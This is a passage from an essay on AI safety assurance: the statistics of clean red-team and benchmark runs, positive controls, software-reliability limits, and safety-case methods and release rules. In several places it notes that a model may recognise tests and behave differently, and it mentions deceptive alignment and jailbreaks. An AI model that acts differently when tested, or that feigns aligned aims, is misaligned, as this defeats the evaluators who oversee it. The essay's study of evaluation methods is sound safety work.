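We update on a clean run by multiplying our earlier odds that the model is dangerous by $\Lambda_0$. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench gives $\Lambda_0 \approx 0.073$, which divides the odds by about 14. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous would lower that only to about 44%.

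Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean tests needed to divide the odds by a chosen factor $k$, which depends on what a wrong decision would cost:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln k}{\ln(1-p_s) - \ln(1-p_u)} \approx \frac{\ln k}{p_u - p_s}.$$

With a dangerous rate of 1%, it takes 138 clean tests to halve the odds, 458 to cut them tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold. If the harm is ten times rarer, each figure is about ten times larger.

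A demanding test also fails many acceptable models. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through 299 tests without a harmful answer only about 22% of the time. The claim that this model's harm rate is below 1% is true, but its developer will probably need a longer test that tolerates a few failures to support it.

Kaur also calculates the probability of a false pass, which is $(1-p)^n$ for a model with harm rate $p$:

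| True harm rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model that gives one harmful answer in a hundred would almost never pass it, but a model that gives one in ten thousand would pass about four times in five.

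For any budget there is a harm rate below which no clean run helps enough. If testers can run at most $N_{\max}$ independent tests, and $p_s$ is half of $p_u$, this boundary is

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{2\ln k}{N_{\max}}.$$

With a limit of 100,000 tests, $p_{\min}$ is about 1 in 72,000 even if the developer only wants to halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, because nobody has good measurements. The limit of 100,000 is also an assumption about cost. If testers could run ten million independent tests, $p_{\min}$ would fall by a factor of 100.

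A stricter scoring rule can also move a danger across the boundary. If graders count partial help with a weapon as harmful too, the harm rate goes up and fewer tests are needed to draw a conclusion about it, but that conclusion is then about partial help.

Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. But as Kaur acknowledges, the single harmful answer is also evidence for a lower rate, because a 1% model would give about five in 520 prompts and a 0.5% model two or three. A clean run outweighs a single failure that counts against the model only for dangerous rates between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%. At lower rates the failure counts for more. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of giving one, while Kaur calculates that when harm is rare, clean runs are almost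 no evidence that it is incapable.

### Likelihood ratios and severity

A likelihood ratio compares only two chosen hypotheses, and Mayo warns that the better of the two may still be badly supported. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% figure.

Kaur's formula can mislead in the same way. Suppose we call a harm rate of 10% dangerous and 5% acceptable. The 300 clean tests favour 5% over 10% by about eleven million to one. But a model with a 5% harm rate would produce 300 clean results only about once in five million attempts, so the data refute the 5% hypothesis too. The claim that the harm rate is below 1% avoids this problem because the alternative is a rate of 1% or more, and the two cover every possibility.

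Severity also does not account for how common dangerous models are. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 990 have a harm rate of 1% and ten are harmless. After 300 tests each, about 49 of the 990 will have clean records, as will the ten harmless ones. About five in six of the models with clean records are therefore dangerous, even though the 300 tests catch about 95% of dangerous models.

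Kaur's method can allow for this because it starts from prior odds. Mayo objects to giving prior odds to a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a harm rate, unless a random process produced it. Mayo also rejects the view, common among Bayesian statisticians, that a test's severity stops mattering once the data are in, because researchers could then search for a flattering result and report it without discounting it for the search. Both sides have a point. A regulator who sees many models should care how many of them are dangerous. A developer with one new model usually has no such figure, but can still say how often the test would have caught a dangerous one.

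### Discrimination and positive controls

Red teams do more than send fixed lists of prompts, so Kaur also gives a general version of the formula. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test procedure gets a harmful answer from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it gets one from an acceptable model. Each clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

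Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the chat model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. A benchmark for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much.

Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its graders count ordinary textbook chemistry as harmful. A failed attack by this team cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a third, because $0.1/0.15 = 2/3$. Five independent failures cut the odds by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than a single failure by the first team does. Both teams could still advertise a 90% success rate against dangerous models. Similarly, if a drug test comes back positive for 90% of users and 85% of everyone else,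 a negative result is only weak evidence that someone is not a user.

To find $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. For example, the developer could train a copy of the chat model to help with weapons and hand it to the red team without telling them which copy it is. If the red team got harmful answers from it in 18 out of 20 independent attempts, $q_1$ would be about 0.9, and their failure to get such answers from the real model would be some evidence that it lacks the flaw. That evidence would be very weak if they had succeeded only twice in 20 attempts. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

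The same method can check the graders. Evaluators can mix answers known to be harmful into the pile and measure what share the graders recognise. If they recognise only half, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the true harm rate at 2% instead of 1%.

Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, which other fields would call a negative control. Coston describes economists who look for the effects of a law before it came into force. If they find some, their method is picking up something other than the law. If testers can only establish that $q_0$ is no higher than some figure, Kaur advises using that figure to be cautious. A positive control is also useful only to the extent that it resembles the real model, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently from the copy used as the control.

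Testers must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because if the expert started with a bad idea, all hundred prompts may share it. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to abuse the method in their own favour.

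If three experts each send a hundred prompts and every prompt fails, the result counts as three trials, one per campaign. That puts a ceiling of 63% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Treating the prompts as 300 clean tests would wrongly lower the ceiling to 1%. Most of the strength of this evidence comes from controls. If positive and negative controls have shown that such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, the three failures cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 729.

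### Correlated prompts and unfamiliar requests

Fixed prompts can also depend on one another. Test writers often produce a family of prompts that are versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1% to about 3.4%. This correction is approximate, but Kaur notes that positive correlation always makes a false pass more likely.

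Published results often leave out what readers need to make the correction. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were worse than a standard refusal. Readers can't use these figures to work out the harm rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

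More tests of the same kind don't help if real requests differ from the test requests. Suppose that all 300 test requests are in English and the model gives harmful answers only in Basque. The model will pass however many English tests are run, but anyone who asks in Basque will get a harmful answer every time. More generally, Kaur argues that requests that draw harmful answers may be almost absent from the tests and still make up almost all of real use, so a clean test result doesn't limit the harm rate in deployment. The developer has to add a premise that links the test requests to real use.

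One such premise is that no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the tests. The harm rate in use is then at most $c$ times the rate in testing, so if $c$ is 5, an upper bound of 1% in testing becomes 5% in use. Sampling the test requests from real traffic keeps $c$ close to 1 for ordinary users, but no value of $c$ is large enough to cover attackers who send only kinds of request that the tests left out.

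Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Since the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

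Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They saw no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

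Kaur's verdicts on existing benchmarks also rest on assumed harm rates, because few estimates for frontier models have been published. The ceiling from the rule of three needs no such assumption. But looking up a model's chance of a false pass in the table requires knowing its harm rate, which the tests were supposed to measure. The table is more useful for planning, because a developer can pick the lowest harm rate that would be unacceptable and see how many tests would catch it.

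### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a hundred thousand. The best-known requirement for airliners is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it looks, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

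In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a flight-control system has a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, they would need three billion ten-hour flights without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate, which would take one copy about 3.4 million years.

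Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which takes in ten or more inputs a second. A chat model is more hopeful, because testers can run thousands of copies at once and send weapons requests far faster than real users do. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody has to check whether each output is correct. For a long answer about biology, this may take an expert much longer than the model took to write it. Testers would also need millions of requests that are not variations on a few hundred.

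Finding and fixing faults doesn't overcome the limit either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

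A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. AI developers have the same difficulty. If they retrain the chat model after finding a jailbreak, their earlier clean results apply to the old model, and they need a reason to think the new one is no worse.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, and that combining methods raised the level engineers could demonstrate, but not by enough. Kaur similarly advises that, for dangers below the boundary, the developer should state that clean results can't be used to certify the model against the danger, and name the other evidence that is needed to certify it.

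Tests can still contribute to such a case if they check for something more common than the catastrophe. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a risk limit of one in ten million per year and relies on the model being incapable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody could test for an event that rare by waiting for it. But a model able to cause one might succeed at suitable stand-in tasks most of the time. A few well-controlled test campaigns would then probably reveal that ability. The developer would still need a separate argument that a model which fails the stand-in tasks can't cause the catastrophe in some other way.

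## The view that removing every known doubt is enough

Nobody could test an airliner's software for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. But regulators certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that before the tests begin, engineers already have good reason to believe that the system contains few or no critical faults. Suppose they are 95% confident that it contains none. A system without critical faults will never fail because of one, so the tests only have to address the 5% chance that it has any.

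The engineers can't get that 95% by counting clean tests. Many safety engineers would say it comes from listing the specific reasons the system might be unsafe and removing them one at a time. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) turned this idea into a method now known as eliminative argumentation. They hold that we can trust a claim only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it, so a passed test counts only once we can say which doubt it removes.

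The idea comes from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 dismissed the habit of piling up positive instances. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, illustrates it with Karl von Frisch's work on bees. Von Frisch found that bees returned to a source of sugar on blue cardboard and wanted to know whether they recognised the colour. He varied the shape and smell of the source, in case the bees were following those instead. Each new variation strengthened his hypothesis, but repeating an old one could only confirm that he had not made a mistake the first time. Likewise, another 300 clean tests in English would not reduce the doubt that the chat model misbehaves in Basque.

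### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues call a specific reason for doubt a defeater, and they distinguish three kinds by what the doubt attacks:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim with a counterexample. The developer claims that the chat model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, and an outside tester gets it to do so by posing as a vaccine researcher.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The developer reports 300 harmless answers, but the testers were using last month's version of the model.
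- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The testers used the right version and graded every answer correctly, but the model can tell a test from a real request, so its answers in tests are a poor guide to its answers in use.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose makers claim that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs from trials show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical. The makers have dealt with the first four doubts but not the last two.

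### Why nine out of ten is not 90%

Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six" and call a Baconian probability. A claim with n identified doubts scores 0|n when none of them has been removed and n|n when all of them have. They insist that the score "is not a fraction" and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose the developer of the chat model has identified ten doubts and removed nine, for a score of 9|10. If those nine concern typing errors in the test report and the tenth is that the model may recognise tests, the developer has very little reason to be confident. The score also depends on how the developer divides up the doubts. Splitting one of the nine into ten smaller ones turns 9|10 into 18|19 without any new work. Graydon cites an example from an earlier report by Goodenough and colleagues, in which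 the same evidence scores 1|2 or 3|4 depending on how the analyst counts the parts of the program that the tests missed.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's method, had avoided this problem by putting the tests for a hypothesis in a fixed order, with each test repeating all the earlier variations and adding a new one. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test is then always better supported than a similar one that passes only the third, although nobody can say by how much. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the fixed order, so a higher score no longer guarantees better support. They argue that sensible engineers would not list trivial doubts anyway. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently, and that no published study had shown the counts to be useful despite this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*,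 a 2024 study of the methods in use, also points out that nobody has defined how much confidence should grow with each doubt removed.

Goodenough and colleagues themselves advise readers to look at the doubts that remain rather than the score. This seems right, because a head of safety can learn what to find out next from "We don't know whether the trial users were typical", but not from a score of 4|6.

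### Where doubting stops

Any answer to a doubt can itself be doubted. The graders may have missed harmful answers, so the developer has two biologists check the answers. But perhaps neither biologist knows much about viruses, and neither does the person who vouched for their expertise. Goodenough and colleagues concede that this could go on for ever, and that most people find the thought disturbing at first.

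In practice, the writer of the argument ends each branch with a terminator, a mark showing that doubting stops there. Graydon describes two. "OK" on an inference means that the inference is a tautology, so no circumstances could break it. "Assumed OK" means that raising another doubt seems unproductive. An inference about how a model will behave is never a tautology, so it can be marked "assumed OK" at most. That mark records somebody's judgement, which a reviewer can then find and challenge.

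Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, also mark some doubts as "residual", which means the doubts remain but the writer considers them acceptable. They say that real systems almost always have residual doubts, so a method that allowed none would be impractical.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents a framework that is the most developed version of this view. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it partly because they had seen existing safety cases work poorly when applied to machine learning. The framework keeps the usual tree of claims, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those support the top claim, but has stricter requirements for both the reasoning and the evidence.

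Many safety cases use inductive steps, in which smaller claims suggest a larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. This usually requires an extra premise, which they call a side-claim. For example, an engineer might argue that a test process is sound because the procedure and the method of judging results are sound and the testers used the actual software. That argument is deductive only if it includes the side-claim that nothing else could make the process unsound. If the engineer can't yet support the side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting in a placeholder that reads "something missing here", so that the gap stays visible.

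They also ask whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One of the formulas they discuss is a confirmation measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim. Let $a$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. If the red team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones fails against the chat model, the measure is $(0.9-0.1)/(0.9+0.1) = 0.8$. For the team with success rates of 90% and 85%, it is $(0.15-0.10)/(0.15+0.10) = 0.2$. Kaur's formula uses the same probabilities, so the two approaches agree on the weight of evidence.

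Bloomfield and Rushby mostly use the measure without numbers, to ask whether an unsafe system would have produced the same evidence. In one of their examples, a developer offers as evidence that a system "passed N tests". But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its developer ignores the failures along the way, so the developer has to claim N passes in a row and no failures at any other time. The chat model's developer should be able to say the same of the 300 clean results, and should not have picked them as the best of six runs of the set.

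Bloomfield and Rushby call the aim indefeasibility. A case is indefeasible if its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

### The premise that the list is complete

Suppose the developer lists three ways in which the chat model could help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The model answers a plain request.
2. An attacker gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak.
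3. A thief steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and removes the safeguards.

Let $H$ be the harm and $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ the three dangers, and suppose the developer has ruled out each danger. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (D_1 \lor D_2 \lor D_3), \qquad \neg D_1,\ \neg D_2,\ \neg D_3, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is that if the harm happens, it happens in one of these three ways, and it won't happen in any of them, so it won't happen. The conclusion is a positive claim of safety, and it follows by deduction.

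The first premise is the side-claim that the list is complete, and without it we can't conclude anything about $H$. Suppose the developer also sells a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further on their own data, and one customer trains it to stop refusing. The developer's three findings are still true, but the model is helping to make a weapon.

The same problem arises if the developer claims only that each risk is small. The total risk is then at most

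$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{other}}$ is the risk from dangers that are not on the list. If each listed risk is below 1 in 100,000, together they come to less than 3 in 100,000. But no test of the listed dangers puts any limit on $p_{\text{other}}$, so the total could be far higher. For the lift controller, a reader could check that the list of instructions was complete by reading the code. The developer of a chat model has no code to read that would settle which dangers exist.

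Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, show how challenging this premise can improve a case. An electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine, with the side-claim that nothing else matters. A critic objects that each of them may be fine now and fail soon. The three checks were correct but incomplete, so the electrician has to add claims about how long the parts will last, for instance that the bulb is an LED. A developer who has shown that a chat model is harmless on release day may also need to add claims about later safety, since attackers can find new jailbreaks after release.

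### Closing a case with doubts remaining

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will always remain, but they require people to know about these doubts, examine them and make a conscious decision about each. Bloomfield and colleagues spell out the resulting rule for closing a case. A case is open, and its top claim counts as unsupported, while any doubt about it is active, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". It closes when its authors have completed the argument and either refuted each doubt or accepted it as a residual risk. To accept a doubt, they must write down why the risk is tolerable, considering how likely it is and how bad the result would be.

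This rule is cautious by default, because an unexamined doubt blocks the conclusion. But it sets no limit on tolerable risk, and a developer in a hurry could close almost any case by accepting enough doubts. The protection it gives therefore depends on who may accept them. In established safety engineering, according to Feakins and colleagues, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

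Small doubts about the parts of a safety case may add up to too much doubt about the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a template safety case arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reader had to be 99.3% confident in each, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With a hundred such components, the reader would have to be 99.95% confident in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3% where a component depends on a forecast. They add that separate lines of argument for the same claim might ease the problem.

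Bloomfield and Rushby don't use such numbers to decide whether a case succeeds. They mention a review of twelve other methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, all of which could be made to give implausible answers. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether the argument is sound, then use probabilities to see which parts need more work. This avoids false precision, but if a case has a hundred slightly doubtful parts, someone still has to judge how much doubt they add up to.

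### Doubts that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that it counts only the doubts somebody thought of. A developer who identifies one doubt and removes it scores 1|1, which is total confidence on this scale. A developer who searches for a year, finds 50 doubts and removes 48 scores 48|50, despite probably knowing far more about the system.

Goodenough and colleagues build the objection into the method. In their keypad example, the step from "we have dealt with all the design errors we identified" to "we have dealt with the design errors" carries a standing defeater, which is that some errors may not have been identified. This is honest, but somebody still has to remove that defeater. Diemert and colleagues point out that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?"

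Their own answer is that experienced people using a systematic method will miss little. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. An engineer who does this for a pump will probably think of most of what can go wrong, because the pump has a parts list and other pumps have failed before. A trained network has no such parts list, and a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could. Even for ordinary systems, Bloomfield and colleagues say that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

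Independent reviewers can help too. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company attack the safety case itself, as a red team attacks a model, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good outside reviewers are a strong defence, but note that they tend to come in only occasionally and mostly late. By then, changes may be expensive.

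Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is not safe. This team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater, so it can put all its effort into the weakest point. But a team working in complete isolation may raise doubts that have nothing to do with the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are when they proposed them.

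These are all searches, and a search that finds no missing danger is good evidence that the list is complete only if it would probably have found a danger that was missing. This view therefore relies on the idea of a severe test at its most important step. A developer could measure the reviewers as Kaur suggests measuring a red team, by deleting a known danger from a finished safety case and checking how often they notice. This would show how well they spot familiar dangers, but not how well they imagine new ones.

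### What frontier AI cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly lack the groundwork that would support such a list. In established practice, engineers define the system and its setting, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They then eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the rest, and keep a log of what they did. They build the safety argument from this work, which starts before the design is fixed and continues until the system is retired. AI developers mostly begin the argument once the model exists, when it is too late to decide, for example, whether it should learn about weapons.

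They illustrate the alternative with weapons knowledge. A model picks it up from training data too vast for the developer to remove all of it, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, a technique to reduce the harmful answers that still get through. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that. At each stage, there is a record of the remaining danger and the response to it.

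They also find steps in published AI safety cases that have no argument. In one cyber template, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, and the template doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer could attach a doubt to that claim, and the case would stay open until somebody addressed the doubt.

Feakins and colleagues make a good case that AI developers have skipped this work, but it is less clear that doing it would produce a complete list of dangers. They say that nobody yet knows which hazardous events to identify for a frontier system. The top claim in their worked example is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the example covers only two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. They offer it as a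 basic illustration, and a full case would also need an argument that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

### Arguing for safety and arguing against it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection to safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a language model. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest (confirmation bias), so engineers whose company asks them to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Diemert and colleagues give the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. The people who wrote its safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway".

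Eliminative argumentation is meant to make the bias useful by giving engineers the opposite task. BlackBerry QNX supplies operating systems for cars and other machines. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company asked the engineer preparing a safety case to record every doubt and argue that the system was unsafe. The company says that this shone a "harsh, cold light" into the corners of the argument, but that is its impression and not the result of a comparison with cases prepared in the usual way.

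Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to keep the positive argument that the system is safe and attach doubts to it. Either way, the people who list the doubts often also decide when to dismiss them, which can let the bias back in. An engineer who wants to ship the chat model could write "the model may recognise tests" and mark it as resolved without further investigation.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often leave their reasons for such decisions implicit. They warn that this lets people game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard form for each doubt that records who raised it and how, which version and part of the system it concerns, and how serious it would be if true. Anyone who dismisses a doubt must give a reason, and anyone who claims to have fixed the problem must state the limits of the fix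 and any remaining risk. The form also keeps a record of rejected arguments.

On the card for the doubt about recognising tests, the developer might write that they dismissed it because the model had never mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. A reviewer could then object that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or that the reason applies only to the version tested. The reviewer could raise neither objection if the developer had written only "resolved". Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and left studies with other users for later. They have shown that engineers can fill in the cards, but not that doing so leads them to wrongly dismiss fewer doubts.

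## The view that a rule fixed in advance supplies the last step

Suppose the developer of the chat model has done everything Mayo and the safety engineers ask for. The 300 tests came back clean, positive controls showed that the red team catches most dangerous models, and someone has answered or accepted every listed doubt. The head of safety could still ask for another month of testing, because some risk always remains. On the fourth view, someone therefore has to decide to end the inquiry, since evidence never ends it by itself, and that decision is defensible if it follows a rule fixed before anyone saw the results.

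### Accepting a claim as a decision

Neyman gave this view its statistical form. He held that accepting a hypothesis meant choosing one action over another and didn't require believing it. A factory inspector who tests a sample of light bulbs and accepts the batch has decided to ship it. Neyman and Egon Pearson wrote in 1933 that a test can't show whether a particular hypothesis is true, but that we can choose rules for acting on tests so that we are not wrong too often in the long run.

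Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the acceptable rate of error depends on how bad a mistake would be. Nobody ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The physicists who set off the first atomic bomb must have accepted that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wanted to know why they thought the probability was high enough and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, turns the argument into advice that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

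Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. For example, the evidence that the chat model's harm rate is below 1% might be good enough for a release to fifty vetted biologists but not to the public. Testers would have to pick one of these uses in order to "accept" the claim, but they can report a probability that is useful for both.

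Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 95% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 95%. His point has some merit, since a tester who reports an upper bound of 1% on the harm rate has already decided that the graders were good enough and the prompts close enough to independent. A later article, *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

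For a safety case, this dispute is only about who makes the value judgement. If Jeffrey is right, the testers can leave all of it to the head of safety, and if Rudner is right, they make part of it themselves. Either way, the head of safety has to release the model or hold it back. People who write safety cases already accept some statements as a basis for decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a useful assumption as one that people accept for the purposes of reasoning or decision, whether or not it turns out to be true.

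### What a verdict settles

Courts have long made decisions of this kind. A verdict of not guilty means that the prosecution didn't prove its case, not that the defendant is innocent, and the court lets him go. The court can't wait until everyone is certain, because in the meantime he has to be either in prison or free.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is unclear, which in a criminal trial is acquittal. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, and it varies with what is at stake. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury only has to find the claim more likely than not. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. The two juries didn't hear exactly the same evidence, but both verdicts could have been correct even if they had.

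The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Juries don't calculate like this, but the example shows how a standard of proof can follow from a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

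A sign-off is like a verdict in that it settles what happens to the model without showing that the model is harmless. But the default is not to release the model, whereas a criminal court acquits unless guilt is proved.

### The parts of a closure rule

"Release the model if it passes testing" isn't much of a rule, because it leaves nearly everything to be argued about later. A fuller one for the chat model might go like this:

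- Claim: fewer than 1% of weapons requests from paying customers get a harmful answer.
- Tests: an outside laboratory sends 915 fresh requests, after showing on a positive control that its graders recognise harmful answers.
- Pass mark: no harmful answers.
- Default: no release.
- After a failure: the developer fixes the cause and faces a longer test.
- Signature: the head of safety, who doesn't report to the product team.
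- Amendments: the board may change the rule in writing, but only before the next test begins.
- Lapse: approval ends after six months, or earlier if the model, its safeguards or its customers change.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) sets a rule of this kind for an automated evaluator, a program that looks for faulty components in a simulated decision-making system. A false report is one that calls a healthy component faulty. The evaluator would pass if the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-report rate was no more than 20%. It made no false reports on 20 healthy components, so the limit was 13.9% and it passed. With one false report, the limit would have been about 21.6% and the evaluator would have failed.

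Zhu and Chang also give separate verdicts on whether the test ran as planned and whether the evaluator met the limit. Next to each verdict, they rule out an inference from it. "Executed" doesn't mean that the result was good, and "safety confirmed" doesn't mean that fewer than 5% of reports are false. An AI developer could take the same precaution, because people can easily mistake "we completed every planned test" for "the model passed".

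A test can also end without a pass or a failure. In 17 of the 72 combinations of component and operating condition, Zhu and Chang had too little clean data for a comparison, so the evaluator gave no verdict. Counting those cases as passes would have treated missing data as evidence of safety. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), the researchers wrote one plan for a negative result and another for a test that nobody could evaluate. A program later applied their rule and returned "No-Go", and the work stopped without anyone having to decide to stop it.

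The rule should also cover what the developer may do and claim after a failure, because that is when the developer most wants to renegotiate. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set out in advance what it would claim under each possible outcome and promised never to lower a threshold after seeing data. All three of its initial tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

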